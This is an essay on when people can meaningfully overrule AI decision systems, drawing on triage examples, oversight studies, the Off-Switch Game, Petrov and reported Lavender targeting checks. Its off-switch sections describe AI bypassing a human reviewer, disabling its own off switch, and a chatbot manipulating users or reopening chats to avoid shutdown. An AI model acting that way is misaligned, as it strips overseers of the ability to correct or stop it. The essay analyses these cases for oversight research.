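The 23% figure assumes that the software and the nurse make mistakes independently, but they may not. Suppose they are as accurate as before (95% and 85%), but normal vital signs lead both to make the same mistakes, so that both are wrong about 400 patients in every 10,000 instead of 75. The software alone is wrong about 100 patients, and the nurse alone about 1,100. When they disagree, the software is therefore wrong 8% of the time instead of 23%.

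Shared errors therefore strengthen the case for deferring to the machine when it and the person disagree, but they also make agreement less reassuring. The two are now wrong in 4.5% of the cases where they agree, up from 0.9% when their errors were independent. Pozzi and colleagues borrow the term "false confirmation" for a doctor and an AI system that agree on the wrong answer. A rule about whom to follow in a disagreement cannot catch these cases, because it applies only when the two disagree.

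### What happens when people have the final say

If the argument for deference is right, people who can overrule a better system should do worse than the system alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The paper measured differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' g, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

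People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but overall they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.23). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two (−0.54), but it beat both when the person was better (0.46).

Two tasks from a single experiment, with equally accurate AI, show the difference:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
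|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports this. If their errors were independent, at least one of the two, person or AI, would be correct on 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds, so someone who always knew which to believe could reach those scores. With the AI's help, people got most of the way to that score on the birds, but on the reviews they did worse than the AI alone, even though it left plenty of room for improvement.

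Their update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI and draws on almost entirely different studies, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.35). Only 171 results address the second comparison, because most experiments never tested the AI on its own. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but this finding was exploratory.

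These results support deferring to the AI where it is known to be better than the person. The researchers knew which was better because they had the right answers. A hospital has to measure both its nurses and its software on its own patients to find out. Most of the tasks in the 2024 review also involved choosing from a fixed list of options. In the smaller number of tasks where people created something, combining people and AI did less harm and may have helped.

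### Disagreements that accuracy can't settle

Everything so far assumes that there is a right answer and that one side has it. *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor* (Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel, 2022) separates three kinds of conflict, with the example of a doctor who checks for breast cancer using an AI system. With her first patient, the doctor reaches a different conclusion from the system because she copied down the treatment history wrongly, which is a *mistake* she should correct. With the second, the system misreads the images and reports late-stage cancer in a woman with no complaints, which is a *malfunction*. Only the third case is a *meaningful disagreement*. The system reports early cancer and the doctor sees none, but she can see how it reached that conclusion and isn't sure enough to dismiss it.

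Kempt and colleagues argue that a doctor can meaningfully disagree with an AI system only if she can understand how it reached its suggestion. If it gives only a verdict, she has nothing to argue with. They worry that such a verdict still puts her under pressure, because she has to justify departing from it while nobody can get a justification from the system. Doctors may then stop proposing rare diagnoses, or wait for the system's suggestion and agree with it. They propose that the doctor keep the final decision and what they call the "prerogative to be wrong", because only she can take responsibility. But she still owes reasons for rejecting a reasonable suggestion, just as she would with a colleague's second opinion.

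This is a fair account of what the doctor owes her patient. It is less helpful while she is deciding, because a mistake, a malfunction and a meaningful disagreement can look the same until someone finds the error.

Showing her the system's reasons may not help much either. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes a study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues in which people read short biographies and could overrule an AI's guess about whether each person was a teacher or a professor. They were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule it when the explanation highlighted words such as "he" or "she" instead of words about the job, but those overrides were no more accurate. The highlighted words gave people a reason to suspect bias but didn't show them which answers were wrong. The evidence on explanations in general is mixed. They made no significant difference in Vaccaro and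 colleagues' first review, but in the second they were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

In a separate paper, Kempt and Nagel propose that a doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic system should ask another doctor. The nurse example shows why this could work. As before, the software is right 95% of the time, but now there is a second nurse who is right 85% of the time and errs independently of the others. If she agrees with the first nurse, the chance that the software is wrong rises from 23% to 63%. If she agrees with the software, it falls to 5%. Overruling the software only when both nurses disagree with it would raise accuracy from 95% to about 96.5%. The gain would be smaller in practice, since two nurses looking at the same man will tend to make the same mistakes.

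Pozzi and colleagues object that a second opinion takes time that an urgent case may not allow, and that the second doctor may suggest yet another treatment. They also think the debate focuses too much on who is right. In their invented case, a 75-year-old man with a small clot in the lung has a history of internal bleeding and is afraid of blood thinners. An AI system recommends a full dose, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. The system and the doctor could have the same evidence and estimates and still reach different recommendations, because the system gives more weight to preventing a fatal clot and the doctor to preventing a fatal bleed. A better accuracy score for the system wouldn't show which weighting is right for this patient, and he should have a say in that choice.

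Someone who favors deference could accept this, take only the probabilities from the system, and leave the weighting to the doctor and patient. That division seems right where it's possible, but it is harder with a label like "low risk", which combines a probability with someone's view of how much risk is acceptable.

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol can handle every disagreement, and that a doctor can often find a middle course, such as a shorter treatment. This approach suits a doctor who can revisit a decision over several hours better than a triage nurse who has two minutes to decide. The nurse may still need a default that she can depart from.

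### What the power to override is worth

So far the accuracy of the nurse and the software has determined who should yield. It also determines how much her power to step in is worth. Suppose an AI agent proposes an action that has an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20 (invented figures again):

| Reviewer | From good actions | From bad actions | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
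| None, or one who always approves | 8.0 | −4.0 | 4.0 |
| Perfect | 8.0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Blocks half the bad and a tenth of the good | 7.2 | −2.0 | 5.2 |
| Blocks half of each, as with a coin toss | 4.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 |

A reviewer who always approves adds nothing. The third reviewer misses half the bad actions but is still worth having if her time costs less than 1.2. With these figures, a reviewer helps only if she blocks bad actions at more than twice the rate she blocks good ones.

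*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the same choice from the machine's side. A robot's only goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain how much she would value a particular action. It can act at once without consulting her. It can propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

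If the human always allows good actions and blocks bad ones, waiting is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off. If the action could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better. In the example, waiting is worth 8, acting is worth 4 and switching off is worth 0, so the robot gains 4 by leaving the off switch alone. It gains because her decision gives it information about whether the action is good.

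The result weakens when the human makes errors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. The third reviewer in the table is good enough for the robot to wait, since 5.2 is more than 4. The fourth isn't, and a robot that cared only about her interests would bypass her. In her case, the argument for deference leads to the uncomfortable conclusion that a machine would be justified in disabling its own off switch.

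The accuracy of the robot's uncertainty also matters. Suppose it wrongly estimates that the action has only a 1% chance of being bad. It then calculates that acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting for the third reviewer is worth about 8.8, so it acts without her, even though her review is worth having. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a later version of the model, reaches the related conclusion that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch working only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

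In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption but keeps a perfectly rational human with the same goals as the AI. In its example, an assistant has some code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is of the older or the newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

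| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the average rises to 1.75. So under the best plan for both, the assistant bypasses the user half the time, even though she is perfectly rational, because she can't see what makes the older code fairly safe.

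Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows about the situation, that side can safely make every decision. Neither the nurse nor the software knows everything the other does, since she can see the man's sweat and it can process more of his history than she can read in a minute. Giving the human somewhat more information can mean that the AI defers to her less often under the best plan, and so can adding a limited channel for messages between them. Neither change ever lowers the value of the best plan.

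Telling the user everything solves the problem. If the assistant could tell her which type of code it had, she could run it only on the matching version, for an average of 2, and the assistant would never need to act alone. The label "low risk" contains far less information. A screen that also listed the software's inputs would show the nurse that the man's colour and sweating were not among them.

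## What a real choice to disagree requires

The nurse can always change the "low risk" category with a button on her screen, but the button helps the grey, sweating man only if she has a reason to press it and pressing it gets him to a doctor sooner. An overseer has a *real choice to disagree* in a given case if, had the system been wrong, she could have noticed the error and acted on it, and her action would have changed the outcome.

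This definition concerns what would have happened if the system had been wrong, whether or not it was. A nurse can therefore have a real choice even on a day when the software makes no mistakes and she changes nothing. She can also have a real choice about some mistakes but not others. For example, she can tell when the software underestimates how ill a man is if he looks ill, but not if he looks well and has a slow internal bleed.

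"Could have noticed" has to mean "could have noticed with the time, attention and information her job allows", because someone with a free afternoon and the full medical record could notice almost anything.

A real choice to disagree requires more than the formal right to override. The telephone nurse may have the same override button and written authority as the nurse at the desk, but her summary leaves out the near-faint, so she has no reason to use them.

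A high override rate doesn't show that the choice is real either. Suppose three nurses each see 1,000 patients, and the software is wrong about 50 of them each time (invented figures):

| Nurse | Overrides | Wrong labels corrected | Right labels overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at every patient | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Overrides 30% at random | 300 | 15 | 285 |
| Approves without looking | 0 | 0 | 0 |

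The nurse who overrides the software at random disagrees with it six times as often as the careful nurse but corrects fewer than half as many wrong labels. She is just as likely to overrule the software when it is right as when it is wrong.

### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the view that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

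- *Causal power*: she can make enough of a difference to the relevant part of the world.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation in which she has to decide.
- *Self-control*: she can decide on any course of action open to her and follow through with it.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants what someone in her role should want, which here means reducing risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

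A person without causal power may still appear to have it. Sterz and colleagues call an option that makes no relevant difference a "pseudo-option". Their examples are a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the person's input by default. The nurse would have a pseudo-option if she could mark the man as urgent but the doctors kept working through the software's original list. An unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line for no good reason, is still a real one.

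A person's epistemic access includes knowing what they can do about a problem. A nurse who recognises that the man is ill but doesn't know that she may change his category lacks part of that access. She needs only enough knowledge to do the job.

An overseer's self-control can fail through no fault of her own. If overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind will wander, the oversight fails, however willing she is. But a split-second decision to hit a stop button can count as self-controlled.

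Overseers can have the wrong intentions out of ill will, as when a racist overseer of a university admissions system overturns high rankings for people of colour. The way an organisation defines the job can also give overseers the wrong intentions. A hiring manager who must both correct unfairness and invite only the strongest-looking candidates may neglect correcting unfairness in order to invite those candidates.

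On this account, the first three conditions (causal power, epistemic access and self-control) make a person morally responsible for an outcome. They are also close to what she needs to have a real choice to disagree, since she needs epistemic access to notice an error, and self-control and causal power to act on it in a way that changes the outcome. Fitting intentions determine whether she uses that choice well.

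The nurse who overrides at random could be failing in either of two ways. If she can see her patients but doesn't care which of them she moves up the list, she has a real choice and fails on intentions. If she is guessing because she has only a label to go on, she fails on epistemic access and has no real choice. The hospital would see 300 overrides in both cases, but it would need to discipline her in the first and give her better information in the second.

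A nurse who agrees with the software 1,000 times because it was right each time meets all four conditions if she looked at every patient and would have objected to a wrong label. But a long run of correct labels can make her complacent, which Sterz and colleagues suggest could count as a failure of either self-control or intentions. She may therefore have had a real choice with the first patient and lost it by the thousandth. That would matter even with very good software, because software that gets 1,000 labels in a row right could still have an error rate of about 3 in 1,000.

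Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient" to meet the conditions, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different things, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. The list is therefore more useful for identifying what an overseer lacks than for deciding whether she has enough of it.

### What it takes to notice and to step in

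Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into smaller steps, which makes it easier to see where it fails. To notice a problem, the overseer must have the right information available, detect it, and interpret it correctly. The nurse at the desk could see that the man is sweating, but she won't detect it if she never looks up, and she will misinterpret it if she attributes it to the hot weather.

One framework for human intervention distinguishes *oversight capability*, which belongs to the person, from *intervention feasibility*, which depends on the circumstances. Capability covers the overseer's authority, skill, willingness to act, understanding of the situation and coordination with others who share the job. A test of the framework on a hiring system with two official overseers revealed a risk that responsibility would be spread so thinly that neither would act.

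Feasibility covers how often the nurse has to step in, how much time and effort it takes, how much money it costs, how it could affect her reputation, how urgent it is, and what harm a wrong intervention could do. Suppose she can accept a label with one click but needs four minutes to override it. If she doubts ten labels in a shift, overriding them all takes 40 minutes, during which other patients wait. She may start to override only when she is nearly certain, although her authority hasn't changed.

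The four conditions don't easily account for the burden of overriding, because a burdensome option is still an option. A nurse who lets a sick man wait to save four minutes of typing had a real choice and made a bad one. But if the typing would take those four minutes away from a child who is struggling to breathe, it seems wrong to say that she could simply have overridden the label. And if no doctor or bed is free, changing the man's category may not change what happens to him, in which case she lacks causal power. A hospital can cause any of these problems by cutting staff, without changing the software.

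### Two possible additions

A real choice to disagree may also require that the overseer has evidence the system did not select, and that she faces no penalty for a reasonable override that turns out to be mistaken.

It seems best to treat independent evidence as part of epistemic access, which already covers having enough information, and to require it wherever the system's account might not reveal a mistake. It is not strictly necessary for every kind of error, since the telephone nurse can catch a self-contradictory summary from the summary alone. But it deserves explicit mention because an overseer can have a great deal of information and still be unable to find the errors that matter. Ten more pages of summary would make the nurse feel better informed, but if the software left the near-faint out of all ten, she would be no closer to noticing it. She needs evidence that would look different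 if the label were wrong, such as the man's own account of his morning.

A penalty works differently, because it leaves people able to disagree with a system but makes them worse off for doing so. Sterz and colleagues discuss this problem under accountability. An overseer may be more attentive if she has to justify her decisions, but if she has to file a report after every override and expects to have no good explanation, she may leave the output alone. A severe enough threat might also take away her freedom of action, which Sterz and colleagues count as part of self-control.

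A real choice to disagree depends most on whether wrongly overriding the machine and wrongly following it have similar consequences for the person deciding. Suppose the nurse faces an hour of questions whenever an override turns out to have been unnecessary, but nobody questions her for following a wrong label. Agreeing is then safer for her however ill the man looks. If the hospital instead blamed her for every missed emergency and never for a false alarm, she could protect herself by marking everyone as urgent. A fair rule would judge either kind of mistake by whether her decision was reasonable on the evidence she had.

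So a choice to disagree can be real even if staff are penalized for using it. But any assessment of whether ordinary staff will use it should consider penalties, since a hospital can't rely on all of its nurses to be brave.

### A mathematical version

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, mathematically describe a similar idea, in which a human can ask an AI system to shut down. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. It might steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or respond to a request to stop by opening a new chat window.

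In their notation, H = 0 means that the human asks for shutdown, S = 0 means that the system and any others it has created actually shut down, and U is how good the outcome is for the human. They define three properties:

- *Obedience*: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If someone made the human ask for shutdown, the system would certainly shut down.
- *Vigilance*: if the expected value of U, given what the human can observe, is lower when the system continues than when it shuts down, then H = 0. She asks for shutdown whenever she needs to.
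- *Caution*: the expected value of U if the system shuts down is at least 0. Shutting it down does no harm on average.

If a system is obedient and cautious and ensures that its human overseer is vigilant, she can provably expect an outcome no worse than neutral. The caution requirement stops a system from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable. A hospital could create the same dependence itself if it let its triage staff go and then couldn't safely switch off faulty software.

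Because of the "do" in the first property, obedience depends on what would happen if she asked for shutdown, even if she never does. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker version, which requires only that any shutdown she actually asks for takes place. A stop button with a cut wire meets the weaker version as long as nobody presses it. The nurse's button also meets it if she has never used it, whether or not the button works. A short or empty record of overrides is therefore poor evidence of causal power, even if every override in it took effect.

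Vigilance is less demanding than it sounds, because it depends on what the human can observe. Someone who always asks for shutdown counts as vigilant, and someone who misses a serious error can too. Suppose 1,000 callers have summaries just like the sweating man's, and five of them are seriously ill in ways the summaries omit. Missing an emergency does 20 units of harm, and calling back someone who is well does 1 unit. Calling everyone back would prevent 100 units of harm and cause 995, so a vigilant nurse lets all 1,000 labels stand. She has used her information correctly, but she had no real choice about any of the five, because nothing she could see distinguished them from the rest.

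To have a real choice to disagree, the human needs both vigilance and enough information to tell a bad case from a good one. Carey and Everitt point out that knowing more about what the system will do helps the human stay vigilant while requesting shutdown less often.

Their account also shows why good results don't prove that anyone is in control. One version of the chatbot manipulates the user and ignores her instructions, but works out what she really wants and shuts down whenever it should. She gets the right outcome until she wants obedience itself. Likewise, very accurate triage software could serve patients well for years even if the nurse's button were disconnected.

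### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for Oko, a satellite system for detecting American nuclear launches. Oko reported one missile and then four more. Petrov correctly judged the reports to be a false alarm. The error came from a satellite called Cosmos 1382.

Petrov had three reasons to doubt the warning besides the gut feeling he described, though people often tell this as a story about instinct. According to Russia Matters, his superiors had briefed him many times that an American attack would be massive, and five missiles were far too few. WGBH reported in 2017 that the system was new and he didn't completely trust it. Soviet ground radar also showed no sign of an attack.

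The radar was Petrov's only separate source of information about what was in the sky, but it may have been of little use at that moment. Physics Today notes that it would have picked up incoming missiles only minutes later, and DePastino explains that it could detect them only once they were above the horizon. Petrov should therefore have expected the radar to show nothing early on, whether or not the attack was real. The number of missiles was probably more informative. If he thought that one real attack in 20 would begin with so few, while nearly every false alarm would show only a handful, the number alone cut the odds of a real attack versus a false alarm by a factor of almost 20.

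That number came from Oko itself, but he knew from elsewhere what an attack should look like, so he could see that the report was implausible. The telephone nurse does something similar when she notices a physical examination recorded in the notes of a phone call. The independent evidence an overseer needs can therefore include background knowledge to check the system's account against, as well as a second view of the situation.

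Petrov barely met the condition of epistemic access. He kept his self-control after what he described as 15 seconds of shock, and his intentions were good. His causal power is harder to judge. DePastino describes a chain of command that ran from Petrov through headquarters and the general staff to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, who would approve a retaliatory strike. But according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff's headquarters. His superiors might also have waited for the radar whatever he told them. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* is right to say only that his decision "is credited with" having prevented a retaliatory attack.

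Petrov had no protection from penalties. Protocol required him to report the launch warning up the chain of command, and the Park Service contrasts the good outcome for humanity with the outcome for his own career. He disagreed anyway, which is a good reason not to include the absence of a penalty in the definition of a real choice to disagree. Warning systems still shouldn't depend on finding operators who will disagree despite the risk of a penalty.

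### Twenty seconds per target

The reported use of Lavender, the Israeli military's system for listing potential targets in Gaza, is nearly the opposite case. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) summarises an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. According to the investigation, Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected Hamas or Islamic Jihad militants, and sources described an internal assessment in which about one identification in ten was wrong. One officer said they spent about 20 seconds checking a proposed target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

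Officers used the 20 seconds only to make sure the target was male, according to an extract from the investigation in Longreads (2024). The army did not require them to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen the target, or to examine the raw intelligence.

If that is accurate, the officers had causal power, because they authorised the bombing, but they lacked epistemic access to nearly every error that mattered. Spending 20 seconds confirming that a target was male would reveal that Lavender had marked a woman, but not that it had wrongly marked a man. One in ten of 37,000 people is 3,700, and the check would expose few of those mistakes. It is less clear whether officers could have taken ten minutes if they had wanted to. If so, some of the failure lies with their intentions, and they had more of a choice than the phrase "stamp of approval" suggests.

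The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes this account. In its response to the Guardian, it denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that IDF directives require analysts to independently examine each target. Analysts who did that properly would have had the epistemic access that the officers said was missing. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully assess the reported claims without access to the IDF's systems.

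The two accounts conflict over what Lavender is, but their descriptions of the checks could both be true, because the IDF's statement describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. Establishing how the checks were done would take records of how long analysts spent on each person, which evidence they opened and whom they rejected.

The independence of that evidence would matter too. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* describes a Human Rights Watch analysis of methods in Israeli military publications. These methods could link someone to an armed group because he shared a chat group with its members or often changed his phone or address. Human Rights Watch cautioned that it didn't have full access to Lavender's inputs. People who have fled their homes also change phones and addresses. An analyst who reopened the same phone records would find the same suspicious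 pattern, and could spend an hour on them without learning why the man had moved.

### Who takes the blame

On Sterz and colleagues' account, a person who lacks causal power, epistemic access or self-control isn't morally responsible for the outcome. Other people may still blame her. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses that term for a human who takes the blame for an action although she had limited control over the automated system involved. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that this part protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

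An Observer column on the blog Memex applies the term to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots in an Air France crash and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car. It could easily apply to the triage nurse too. If the man collapses in the waiting room, the log will show that she approved "low risk" and had a button on her screen to change it.

She can still be to blame. The nurse at the desk saw him sweating and had a working button. The telephone nurse had neither the evidence nor any way of knowing it was missing, so responsibility for the near-faint lies mainly with whoever decided that a summary was enough. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility if each meets the conditions, so a hospital that knowingly gives its nurses 20 seconds per patient can't pass all the blame to them.

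*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how responsible people feel when a machine narrows their choices. Its 274 participants watched ten videos of a delivery drone running into trouble. Each time, they had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. Everyone saw six actions but could select six, four, two or only one, depending on their group. A simulated AI had greyed out the rest as unsafe. The correct action was available on the first nine flights, but on the tenth every action led to a crash.

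Participants with only one selectable action felt less responsible, less knowledgeable and less causally involved than those who could choose from two, four or six, and these feelings didn't differ significantly among the other three groups. The group with one action also made the best decisions, and accuracy didn't differ significantly among the other three. Participants could always reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing couldn't save the drone.

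Faas and colleagues conclude that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. But nobody could have prevented the crash on the last flight, so everyone who chose an action there had only pseudo-options. When participants answered questions about responsibility straight afterwards, those with several buttons still felt more responsible than those with one, though they may partly have been thinking of earlier flights on which they had chosen badly. Their sense of responsibility seems to have depended on how much choice they appeared to have. An organisation that wanted a willing scapegoat could therefore add a second button that does nothing useful.

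The experiment used volunteers who probably had little or no experience with drones, and no real drone crashed. It also measured only how responsible people felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. The paper is inconsistent about whether participants shifted blame elsewhere. Its abstract reports no change in how responsible they held the AI and its developer, but its results include a significant difference for the AI between the group given one option and the group given six.

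A human approval can also protect an organisation without anyone taking the blame. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions. If the officers' accounts of Lavender are right, the record of approvals would suggest that people had judged thousands of cases individually, when hardly anyone had done so.

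### Is this too much to ask?

Someone who runs a hospital or a control room could object that no real job meets these conditions. Nurses get tired, share information badly and have too little time. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring and may be unable to oversee systems of many interacting AI agents in real time. Carey and Everitt concede that their requirement that the human be vigilant with probability one is strict, and that existing methods will sometimes fall short of it. If every overseer fails the test, it can't distinguish good oversight from bad, and it might lead organisations to abandon human review that catches half of all errors.

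The conditions for a real choice can be partly met. A nurse who can notice the man sweating but can't detect the internal bleed has a real choice about one important kind of error, and that is worth having even though it is incomplete. It helps a hospital to know which errors she can catch, how often she catches them, and how bad the others are.

An organisation can also divide the work of oversight. Gaube and colleagues propose separate layers, in which one person checks individual outputs as they appear, others look for patterns across many cases, and others enforce rules and contracts. The nurse then doesn't have to notice that the software has been getting worse for three months, because someone reviewing the results over that period can. This helps with errors that recur, but it doesn't protect the first patient harmed by one, because the review happens afterwards.

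Reviewing fewer cases gives people more time for each, and Sterz and colleagues suggest using tools to select the outputs that need human attention. Suppose a nurse has eight hours to review 1,000 chats, or about 29 seconds each, and catches 20% of the wrong labels. If a filter picks out 100 chats that include 80% of the wrong labels, she has nearly five minutes for each. If she then catches 75% of the wrong labels she sees, she catches 60% of them overall. (These figures are invented, but the trade-off is general.) She has no chance to disagree with the 20% of wrong labels that the filter misses, so someone still has to check a sample of the chats it set aside.

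These replies don't justify every job, and they shouldn't. At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. At an hour each, 100 analysts working eight-hour days would need about 46 days. That is slow but possible, and an army that finds it too slow can check fewer names and approve fewer strikes. Fortune (2024) reports that in the past such assassinations were allowed only after a thorough assessment found that the target was a senior Hamas operative.

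If an organisation can't afford any change that would give the person a real choice, it would be honest to stop calling her an overseer. The drone experiment raises this possibility, since its participants performed best when they had no meaningful choice left. The organisation might do better to let the system act alone within tight limits, or not to use it at all. Either way, it would be responsible for the results and couldn't use a nurse's click to shift the blame.

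## Measures meant to keep people able to disagree

A hospital that wants its nurse to have a real choice can change when she sees the label, what appears beside it, or who else looks at the patient. It doesn't have to start by hiring more staff or rebuilding the software. Researchers have tested several such measures. Doubt can also lead people to reject some of a system's correct advice, so a trial that reports only how often they reject wrong advice can make a poor measure look good.

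### Judging before the label appears

Suppose the screen stays blank until the nurse has entered her own category for the grey, sweating man, so that she has to look at him first. If she enters "urgent" and the label then reads "low risk", she has a disagreement to resolve instead of just a label to accept. Like other forms of cognitive forcing, this makes her think before she accepts advice.

The best-known test is Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Its 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates without changing the flavour much. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient for three-quarters of the meals. For the rest, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing the one with the next most, which had little.

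Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away, in some cases with a figure for the AI's confidence. The rest had one of three forcing designs: they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
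| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people with an explained suggestion scored 41 points lower than people with no AI, and forcing recovered 19 of those points. Across all the meals, forcing made no difference. That implies people with a forcing design did slightly worse when the AI was right, at about 67% against 72% by a rough calculation from the averages. A triage desk might well accept that loss in return for fewer errors when the AI is wrong.

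The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so a half-minute wait may work as well as having people judge first. But hiding advice behind a button doesn't keep people from consulting it. In Qazi and colleagues' 2025 trial, about 70% of physicians consulted ChatGPT even though they were free to ignore it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Later results are less encouraging. Judging first gave no detectable protection in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound study. *AI Watchdog* (2026) also cites Vejandla and colleagues' study of mental-health emergencies, in which cognitive forcing did not reduce bias in AI-assisted decisions.

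One reason may be that a first judgement is easy to abandon. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked trainee radiologists why they had changed their reading of a mammogram after seeing the AI's. Sometimes the AI had pointed out something they had missed. In other cases they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

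People who make their own judgement before seeing the AI's can also trust the AI too much when it agrees with them. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more readily, when these matched their own judgement. When the person and the AI are both wrong, that extra trust would make it harder to notice the false confirmation that Pozzi and colleagues describe.

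Forcing may also give the most help to the people who need it least. Buçinca and colleagues measured "need for cognition", meaning how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, people who scored high on this trait chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 2% of the time without forcing and 11% with it. Among the others, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes the trait as stable, which suggests that a hospital couldn't easily train its staff to have it.

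Asked on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system often, Buçinca's participants gave the forcing designs 3.62 and the explained suggestions 3.78, which is not a significant difference, although they found the forcing designs more complex. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that the participants disliked the forcing designs, as people are often said to, but these ratings are milder than that. A nurse who has to follow such a procedure for every patient on a long shift might be less willing to put up with it than someone who does it for 15 minutes online.

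### Explanations and confidence figures

An explanation is supposed to let a nurse find faults in how the system reached its answer, but she can do this only if she can check the explanation. If the screen reads "low risk: temperature 36.8", she can take the patient's temperature again. If it reads "low risk: resembles 4,000 earlier patients who went home", she would need records she doesn't have to check it, and examining the patient herself would be quicker.

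Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments with 731 people on how the effort of engaging with an AI's explanation affects overreliance. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) summarises the work as showing that explanations reduce overreliance mainly when engaging with them takes less effort than doing the task unaided, and when people have some incentive to scrutinise the answer.

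*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of partial explanations, which leave people some of the work. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network. In another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations made people less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions than no explanation did, but full explanations worked better still. In both tasks, people can check the answers themselves with a little effort.

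The meal experiment looks like the opposite case. Its explanations listed the best replacements for the ingredient the AI had picked, with the carbohydrate each would save. They contained nothing to show that the AI had overlooked a starchier item on the same plate. An explanation of "low risk" that covers the man's vital signs could likewise be correct in every detail and still leave out his sweating. (The experiment had no group that saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation, so it can't show whether the explanations themselves did harm.)

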